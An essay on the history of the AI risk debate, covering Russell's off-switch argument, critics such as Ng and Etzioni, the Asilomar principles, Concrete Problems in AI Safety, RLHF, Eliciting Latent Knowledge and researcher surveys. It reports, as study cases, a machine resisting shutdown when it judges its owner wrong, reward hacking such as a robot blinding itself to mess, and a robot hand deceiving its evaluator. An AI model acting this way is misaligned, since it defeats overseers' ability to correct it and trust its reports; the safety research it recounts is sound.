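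In *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell used the example of a robot told to fetch coffee to make the same point about off switches as Omohundro. He proposed a different kind of machine, designed on three principles: its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people choose to do.

An invented example shows why uncertainty helps. A robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone and the owner stops the action only when it would be bad for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide. If it were certain that the action was worth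 +10, it would gain nothing by doing so.

This depends on the owner's judgement. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no better than acting without asking. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her. When TED's head, Chris Anderson, asked why engineers could not simply hardwire obedience to the switch, Russell replied that nobody would want a five-year-old to be able to turn off a self-driving car on the way to school. His design lets a machine resist being switched off by someone irrational or malicious, so the machine must correctly judge who is irrational.

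Russell did not expect a quick solution, because people behave badly, make mistakes that do not reflect what they want, and disagree with one another. He thought the hardest part was weighing many people's preferences against each other. But he could point to a theorem about a simple case and a list of problems to work on, whereas Harris had asked his audience to worry but suggested little they could do about the risk.

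Harris's talk has had more than 6.1 million views, by TED's own count, which shows that the subject could attract a large audience. The figure does not show how many people watched to the end, how many watched more than once, or whether anyone changed their opinion or career as a result. Researchers have to question an audience to learn that, as a group at Harvard did with a talk in 2026.

### Ng, Etzioni and the case for other priorities

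The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel who by 2015 was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and people usually quote the remark as a claim about time. But he was also objecting on grounds of tractability, adding that the problem was so distant that "I don't know how to productively work on that." That objection would have some force even if the danger were only thirty years off.

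In his article *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng argued that almost all the value of deep learning still came from systems that learn from examples people have labelled, and he saw no realistic path from such systems to a threat to humanity. He thought policymakers were already diverting resources from real problems, above all job losses, to "a phantom". At a leading machine-learning conference in December 2015, he again compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation, this time on Alpha Centauri, the Future of Life Institute reported.

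In his talk, Harris answered the part about time by saying that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so being told that it is fifty years away is no comfort. If the safety work takes sixty years, fifty years' notice is not enough. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on superintelligence being far off, but it doesn't help a researcher who wouldn't know what to do with the fifty years. The FLI agenda and Russell's talk were better answers for that researcher because they contained problems that someone could start on. Ng could still have replied that nobody knew whether solving them would help with the machines eventually built, and Open Philanthropy had the same doubt about its own grants.

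Ng also told the reporter that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to sentience or consciousness. Neither Bostrom nor Russell had claimed that it was, and the coffee robot needs only a goal and some ability to plan.

Etzioni challenged the claim that experts were worried. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement. AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied.

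| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

In MIT Technology Review, Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", in an article whose subtitle said that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so the article had in effect counted him among those who saw no threat. They wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the risks of climate change.

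Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured. Its results also fit the earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which the most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level machines. Etzioni offered his poll as reassurance, which is surprising because three-quarters of his respondents expected superintelligence at some point. But Dafoe and Russell's own counter-evidence was weak. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher, but only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as fifteen people. Etzioni replied that he was delighted they agreed on three important matters, apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell.

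Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz took a more practical approach in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a 2015 article in Communications of the ACM. They named five risks that needed work soon: software bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, awkward handovers between machines and people, and effects on jobs and incomes. They judged loss of control to be unlikely and far off but still thought computer scientists should study it. Machines that follow instructions too literally are a small-scale version of Wiener's worry, so work on them might help with both problems. Dietterich's own FLI grant was for work with a similar overlap, on learning systems that would notice when they faced a situation their designers had not foreseen and act cautiously.

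By then the two sides often disagreed more about how to talk about the risk than about what to do. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously and argued that the dispute was hardly a controversy in the usual sense. The sceptics wanted a few good people to start working on the problem and nobody to panic, and most of the worried researchers wanted the same. That was true of Dietterich and Horvitz, but less so of Ng, who thought the fear was already diverting money needed elsewhere.

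### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for the grant recipients, followed by a conference of two and a half days. This time the organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers agreed on anything and, if so, to put it in a statement.

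The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were chosen. The organisers collected opinions from published reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, merged those that overlapped, and sent the list to the participants before the meeting. They then revised it heavily in response to the participants' feedback. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles again, added some, and wrote rival versions of several. FLI then polled everyone on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

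At that threshold, slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block any wording, so the principles that remained were acceptable to nearly all of them. Under one principle, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that people can be assured will align with human values, but the principle includes no method for giving that assurance. Under another, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus.

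The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the principles and agreed with this last one, but he told FLI it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Even 90% support could therefore include people who agreed with a principle but disliked what it seemed to imply. Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the public should know the purpose and methods of every advanced system, whereas the list required explanations only when AI caused harm or assisted in court decisions.

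FLI calls the principles among the most influential of their kind. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, repeats all 23, so they were still in circulation six years later. But such resolutions express a legislature's opinion, and the principles contained no means of enforcement, so a company could endorse all 23 without changing what it did.

### What these events changed

The funding is the clearest effect, because its dates, amounts and recipients are known. It paid academics to study questions for which Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier grant competition, though Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere.

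It also became easier for AI researchers to discuss the danger in public. The December 2015 conference where Ng moved his joke to Alpha Centauri included a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, with panels on when general AI might arrive and on research priorities. LeCun, Legg and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft took part. Omohundro recalled that seven years earlier, members of his audiences had screamed at him. Two anecdotes can't show how a whole profession felt, but presidents of AAAI were now signing a letter on the subject and accepting grants to work on it. Horvitz and Selman had helped organise both the cautious 2009 panel and the Puerto Rico meeting, and between the two the public message had changed from reassurance to a call for research.

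It is harder to say whether the book, the talks or the conferences made researchers more worried. In a 2016 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers who answered wanted more safety research, and only 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noted that until then nobody could tell whether the people speaking up about AI risk were a loud minority. The survey suggests they were not, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with because Müller and Bostrom had not asked the same question three years before.

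AI was also improving quickly. In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Many experts had thought such a win was years away, and Russell opened his TED talk with a picture of Lee's astonishment. Anyone who became worried in those years could have been reacting to Bostrom, to the match or to both. It is also hard to know how much the Puerto Rico conference contributed to the growth in safety papers after 2015, because more capable systems would have given researchers more to study even without it.

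## 2016–2022: Turning a general worry into problems researchers could work on

Andrew Ng said he did not know how to work productively on evil AI. Researchers often face this difficulty. They look for problems that matter, but they also need a way to start, and for many serious problems they have none.

The biologist Peter Medawar defended this habit in a 1964 book review for the New Statesman, dated 19 June by Today in Science History. He was answering the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions, according to LibraryThing's *The Art of the Soluble*. In a passage quoted in Taylor's *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (1991), Medawar wrote that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence. He called research "the art of the soluble" and said that good scientists study the most important problems they think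 they can solve, which was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on anyone's agenda.

The mathematician Richard Hamming went further in *You and Your Research*, a talk to researchers (Hamming, 1986). He said that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although each would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not call them important problems, because a problem becomes important only when "you have a reasonable attack". Someone who uses this definition could believe that AI might kill everyone and still deny that preventing it is an important research problem.

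An attack is much less than a solution, since it may take decades to succeed or may fail. Hamming said that great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 problems they cannot yet attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. If he was right, AI researchers would do very little about the danger for years and then move quickly once somebody found an attack. Medawar's argument leads to much the same forecast, because young researchers need results that other people will admire in order to build a career.

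Hamming also told a story about how little a good argument changes. At lunch, he used to ask chemists what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. They stopped welcoming him at the table. Months later, one chemist told Hamming that he had thought about the questions all summer and was glad of them, but had not changed his research.

### What governments and the public do without a remedy

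The political scientist John Kingdon reached a similar conclusion about governments in 1984. He thought that policy changes only when people are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and politicians have a motive to adopt it, as Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016). Because attention shifts quickly and good proposals take years to develop, experts have to prepare them before anyone asks. Most opportunities to change policy pass unused. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise describes the strongest proposals as technically viable and easy to implement.

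A "solution" in Kingdon's sense is a measure that a government can adopt, so a law requiring AI developers to report accidents would qualify even if nobody knew how to align a system. His model therefore predicts that after a shock, governments will adopt measures people have already drafted, whether or not these address the worst danger. However, the model is hard to disprove. Researchers applied it in 311 studies between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether it is too flexible a metaphor to test.

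The economist Anthony Downs was interested in why the public loses interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle with five stages:

1. A bad situation exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
2. Some event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can quickly fix the problem.
3. People realise that a remedy would cost a great deal and would take away benefits that many of them enjoy.
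4. Some get discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds and others get bored, so interest falls.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though the institutions that people set up during the excitement usually survive.

Government activity gives this some support. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 study of American government organisations, found that their activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. But Downs's own example turned out to be more complicated. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, pollution largely disappeared from the problems Americans named as the country's biggest, but polls showed lasting support for protecting the environment.

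AI risk only partly fits the cycle. Slowing AI down would require sacrifices from the people who use and sell it, much as cutting smog would have required sacrifices from drivers. But Downs had in mind problems from which a minority already suffers, and nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe. He also thought that problems lose attention when they are dull, and people rarely find killer robots dull. His model is more useful for understanding what might follow a public alarm than for understanding 2016 to 2022, when most of the alarm was among experts.

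### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this on climate change in *Solution Aversion*. In their experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century and then evaluated a proposed remedy. Some participants evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others evaluated a free-market remedy, such as new green technology.

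Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) found that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation said they believed temperatures would rise by at least the amount given in the statement, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats gave the same answers whichever remedy they read about. In another experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the effect is not limited to conservatives.

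The 33-point gap is probably an unreliable measure of the effect's size. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so each group of Republicans may have numbered only a few dozen. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) had more than 1,000 participants and found that people who believed in climate change were more likely to support climate policy. As they point out, disliking the policy might lower belief, or disbelief might lower support, and they could not tell which from their data. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested ten kinds of message on 13,544 Americans. Six kinds shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, with little difference between the parties, and none increased donations. A 33-point difference looks very large beside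 these effects, although general attitudes are different from belief in one forecast.

Other psychologists have made a claim that is closer to the case of AI, which has no agreed remedy for people to dislike. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes a highly cited 2011 finding that, among some people, frightening messages increased climate scepticism if they offered no solution and reduced it if they did. If the same is true of AI, warning about it while admitting to having no answer, as Sam Harris did, could make some people more sceptical of the risk. But when Voelkel and colleagues repeated the tests of three highly cited climate messages, they found only limited evidence that the messages persuaded people, so it would be unwise to rely on one such result.

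AI researchers would much rather have more research money than a ban on their research, so solution aversion predicts that they will find the danger more believable when the proposed remedy is a research programme. The open letter of 2015 fits this prediction, since it asked only for more research and even Oren Etzioni signed it, but its mild wording would explain that just as well.

### Cancer, climate change and pandemics

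People sometimes act on a danger before they know how to remove it. The United States passed its National Cancer Act in 1971, when doctors could not cure most cancers. Nearly every government signed up to the Paris climate agreement in 2015 without a complete plan for meeting its goals. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had brought a vaccine against a human coronavirus to market, but several teams did so within about a year.

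In each case, researchers had somewhere to start and a way to tell whether they were making progress. In 1948 the pathologist Sidney Farber reported that a drug had produced temporary remissions in children with acute leukaemia. This was not a solution, but doctors could count the cancerous cells, see the number fall, and try the next drug. Climate researchers can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and track the price of a solar panel. A vaccine team can measure antibodies within weeks, then compare infections between people who got the vaccine and people who got a placebo.

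These dangers also caused deaths or other visible damage, which could be the real reason for the effort. Pandemics suggest that both visible damage and a first step matter. Funding for pandemic preparation tends to dry up after an outbreak ends, even though the laboratory methods remain, so a first step does not guarantee that governments will keep paying. But for a researcher choosing what to work on, a first step with measurable progress is probably worth more than the promise of an eventual solution. AI offers only a partial test, because in the years after 2016 researchers got several first steps without a catastrophe, but the systems were also getting much better.

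### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) for people already working in machine learning. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. They left out superintelligence because they thought such extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise.

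Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | The reward leaves out something people care about |
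| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | The reward has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | People can't check every decision, so it learns from too few answers |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see whether that works | It has to learn by trying things, and some mistakes are very costly |
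| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor with habits that were safe only in an office | It meets conditions that its training did not cover |

The vase is an everyday example of Russell's point about quantities that an objective leaves out. The designers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general rule against unnecessary damage and examined where several candidates would fail.

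The simplest rule penalises the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but such a robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot isn't responsible for what its colleagues do. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of harm. The rule also depends on how the software describes the room, because a spinning fan might count as constant or as changing all the time.

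Another candidate is to penalise influence, so that the robot will not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill the water. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions could carry about what happens next. It works badly here because a button that cuts power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so control of it counts as a single bit. The penalty could also reward the robot for smashing a vase now, because it would then be unable to smash the vase later.

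None of these rules was adequate, but each had a flaw that other researchers could try to fix. Good's earlier call for a docile machine was too vague for anyone to find such flaws in it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned problems of this kind into small computer games with scores. In one of them, an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and a box stands in the way. The researchers also keep a separate performance score, which subtracts 5 points from the reward if the agent pushes the box against a wall and 10 if it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. Suppose a short route earns a reward of 45 but leaves the box in a corner, and a longer route earns 43 and leaves the box where it can still be moved. An agent that maximizes only reward takes the short route and gets a performance score of 35, while a safe agent takes the longer route and gets 43. Researchers could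 now compare methods by score, as people in machine learning are used to doing.

Researchers did take up these problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites at least four other papers with "side effects" in their titles. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and points to a method that treats the reward as an incomplete statement of what the designer wants. The method avoids side effects to some degree, though the results described in the gridworlds paper were on toy problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain what can go wrong. This is decent evidence that specific problems attract work, though some of these researchers might have found the problems on their own.

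### Learning from human preferences

One line of work soon got well beyond toy problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, presented a method for tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. The method partly addresses the problem of scalable oversight described in the 2016 paper, which Christiano and Amodei had also worked on.

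A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score clips to match these choices. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, which take almost no effort to produce, and the person compares new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

If the reward model gives the two clips scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip instead, training adjusts the scores to give that choice a higher probability. After training on enough choices, the model can score clips that no person has seen.

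A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, without anyone writing down what a backflip is. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time. In other tests, including Atari games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

Five years later the method was in commercial use. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained partly with this method to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used a similar method. It is still an open question whether the method is enough for much more capable systems.

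The 2017 work had already given a reason for doubt. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Because a person was judging it from video, the hand instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### From the camera trick to a locked vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) asked what to do about such tricks when people cannot catch them. Christiano wrote the report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded. They imagined an AI system that operates the doors and traps of a vault holding a diamond, while people check on the diamond through a camera. The system can predict the results of any sequence of actions, including some too complicated for people to follow. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.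 People would still see a diamond, but the system's predictions would depend on the theft, so in that sense it would "know" about it.

The obvious remedy, training the system to answer questions using cases where people know the truth, could produce either of two habits. The system could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both habits would score perfectly in training, because the two answers are the same in every case that people can check. They differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when people need the honest answer. The problem is to find a training method that reliably makes the system report what it has worked out.

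The report also gave rules for judging proposals. One researcher describes a training method, and another looks for any plausible way it could produce the wrong habit. A single good counterexample means the first researcher must try again. In early 2022 the centre offered prizes and paid out $274,000, but none of the 197 proposals it received solved the problem.

So a precise problem drew a good deal of effort with no solution in sight, although the money no doubt helped attract it. People could show that a proposal failed, but unlike in the gridworlds, they had no score for judging whether the next one was closer to a solution.

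*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, updated the broader approach of 2016 for large models. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 paper. The new list covered making systems withstand rare events and attacks, detecting hidden faults and unexpected abilities, alignment, and the wider setting in which people use AI, such as the security of computer networks. Researchers could work on much of the list without considering the loss of control of AI.

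### What researchers objected to in 2022

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews and used a language model to extract the objections. He turned the nine most prominent points into statements and asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with them.

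| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed answered, and the percentages describe those respondents rather than the people Gates interviewed. Still, the objections are familiar. Omohundro and Russell had written about the off switch, and half of Ng's argument was that the danger was far off.

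The other half of Ng's argument, that nobody knows how to work on the problem, is not among the nine statements. Its absence may be evidence against the explanation for the lack of interest drawn from Medawar and Hamming. But Gates had presented an argument for the danger, which invites people to say what is wrong with it. If asked why they had never worked on the problem, they might have given different reasons. Also, people who think the danger is a century away have no need to ask whether they could do anything about it.

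Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field to philosophical material. The 2016 paper fits that preference well, yet its vocabulary was still not widely known. In Field's survey, 58% of the experts had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it. For empirical risk minimization, a standard idea from machine-learning courses, the figure was 43%.

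### Did the easier problems replace the original danger?

Some of the people who had worried longest about AI were unhappy with how the field was growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that almost everyone in AI safety worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. On this view, researchers were choosing problems because they were easier to work on, not because solving them would make advanced AI safe. Training a robot to avoid breaking a vase, for example, would not show anyone how to control a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. Another complaint was that learning from human preferences had made chatbots useful enough to sell, and so had sped up the race towards the systems people feared.

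Amodei and colleagues had already said that they expected the same basic difficulties to become more important as systems became more capable, which would make the cleaning robot a small model of the larger danger. The robot hand supports this to some extent. It fooled a person watching through a camera in 2017, and the 2021 vault example involves the same trick on a larger scale. But a small model can leave out an essential part of the danger. The hand had no representation of the person watching, and a method that works on it might fail on a system that has one.

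Christiano answered the complaint about chatbots in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argued that researchers had to try the simplest workable method before they could study its failures and build better ones. He also thought that holding such methods back would mostly have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more sudden. His own career is a small piece of evidence, since he went from the cleaning robot to human preferences and then to the vault, a harder problem much closer to the original worry.

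The easier problems could have drawn few researchers away from loss of control, because hardly anybody worked on it before 2015. Most of the people who took up robustness or side effects probably came from other parts of machine learning. The complaint that these problems diverted effort is stronger for new students and new money. A funder who pays for "AI safety" to reduce the chance of catastrophe could easily end up funding a better image classifier.

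## 2016–2026: What AI researchers say when surveyed

Vael Gates's interviews showed which objections AI researchers raise, but about 100 conversations are too few to show how common each view is. Surveys of thousands of researchers can measure this better, though they have problems of their own. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that polled published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, said in TIME's profile *Katja Grace* that she does them because somebody who looks only at "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" gets quite a different picture of what the field thinks.

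### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of the two later surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025). In 2022 they contacted people who had recently published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 they added four more conferences and journals and got 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people they contacted. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and allowed comparisons between different wordings.

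Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to assume that it would exist some day and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, raised by a minority who gave much larger numbers.

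Each respondent also got one of three questions that were more directly about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Outcome | Replies in 2023 | Gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, once high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 51% |
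| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment (a variant used only in 2023) | 655 | 41% |

The third row is odd. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The two groups were chosen at random, and a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. The gap could also mean that people find a disaster more believable when the question names a cause.

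In 2023, 68% of respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Senior researchers answered much like junior ones.

Respondents were also unsure about particular steps in the argument that AI is dangerous. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an even chance that, once AI did nearly all research and development, Good's feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived. Respondents also considered 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent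 gave each at least an even chance, except taking actions to gain power, which Omohundro's argument depends on.

Comparing the three surveys shows what changed.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
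| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, too large a rise to be chance even though only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The further rise of two points in 2023 could easily be chance. The 70% does not measure support for work on catastrophic risk, because Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research so broadly that a respondent who cared only about biased hiring software could have asked for more of it.

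ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier. But their average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. If AI researchers had been calm mainly because they thought the danger was remote, as Ng's joke about Mars suggests, the earlier date should have made them more worried. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, since respondents from the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest.

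### Important, hard and no more worth working on

Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that a highly capable system gives people what they ask for and not what they want. They then said whether the argument points to an important problem, how hard that problem is, and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI.

In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem at least very important, including 13% who put it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. The pattern was the same in 2022, although researchers had come to rate the problem as more important, urgent and difficult since 2016.

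This is roughly what Hamming's rule would predict, since he thought a serious problem with no obvious attack was a poor use of a scientist's time. Of the survey results, this one comes closest to showing that the lack of a solution keeps researchers away, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody asked respondents for their reasons, and at least two others are plausible. In 2023 the even-chance date for high-level machine intelligence was 24 years away, and researchers might reasonably prefer to wait until machines are closer to that level before studying how to control them. They may also think highly of the problem but see other work as equally valuable, since the "other problems in AI" they compared it with include making medical software reliable. If researchers divided their time according to that answer, a fair number would work on Russell's problem.

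The anonymised answers are public, so it should be possible to test whether difficulty deters people. If it does, respondents who called the problem much harder than other problems should have been less likely to call it valuable to work on today. If they were more likely to, the case for difficulty as the main obstacle would be much weaker.

Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument just before rating it, which may have made the problem seem more pressing than it otherwise would have. On another question, however, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

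### What worries researchers most

A result from a team at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors of recent papers in AI-related fields in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries. In their own words, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer.

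| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and worry about how people use it. They called the 3% a corrective to the attention that long-term risks get. In Responsible AI UK's article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered the headline with "Our survey suggests not".

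The answers don't support that headline. No worry reached 11%, and with 51 categories most shares had to be small. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, but few people would conclude that AI researchers are unconcerned about either. The 3% also excludes answers that the team filed under alignment and control, such as one about making "increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that may not be aligned with people's interests. Some answers may be in both categories, so the share that named at least one of them is between 4% and 7%.

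Concern about catastrophic misuse is harder to find in these numbers. Respondents who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus probably fell under malicious use, along with those who were thinking of fraud. The sample answer that O'Donovan and colleagues print for that category comes from a respondent who says they worry only about what people do with far less intelligent systems, not about superintelligent AI going rogue.

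### Why both surveys can be right

A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of leading to human extinction some day may still name misinformation as her top worry, because she is almost certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election. AI Impacts would count her among the 38% who gave extinction at least a 10% chance, while the UCL team would record her answer as misinformation. If every AI researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would report 100% instead of 38%, and the UCL team would report that nobody named extinction.

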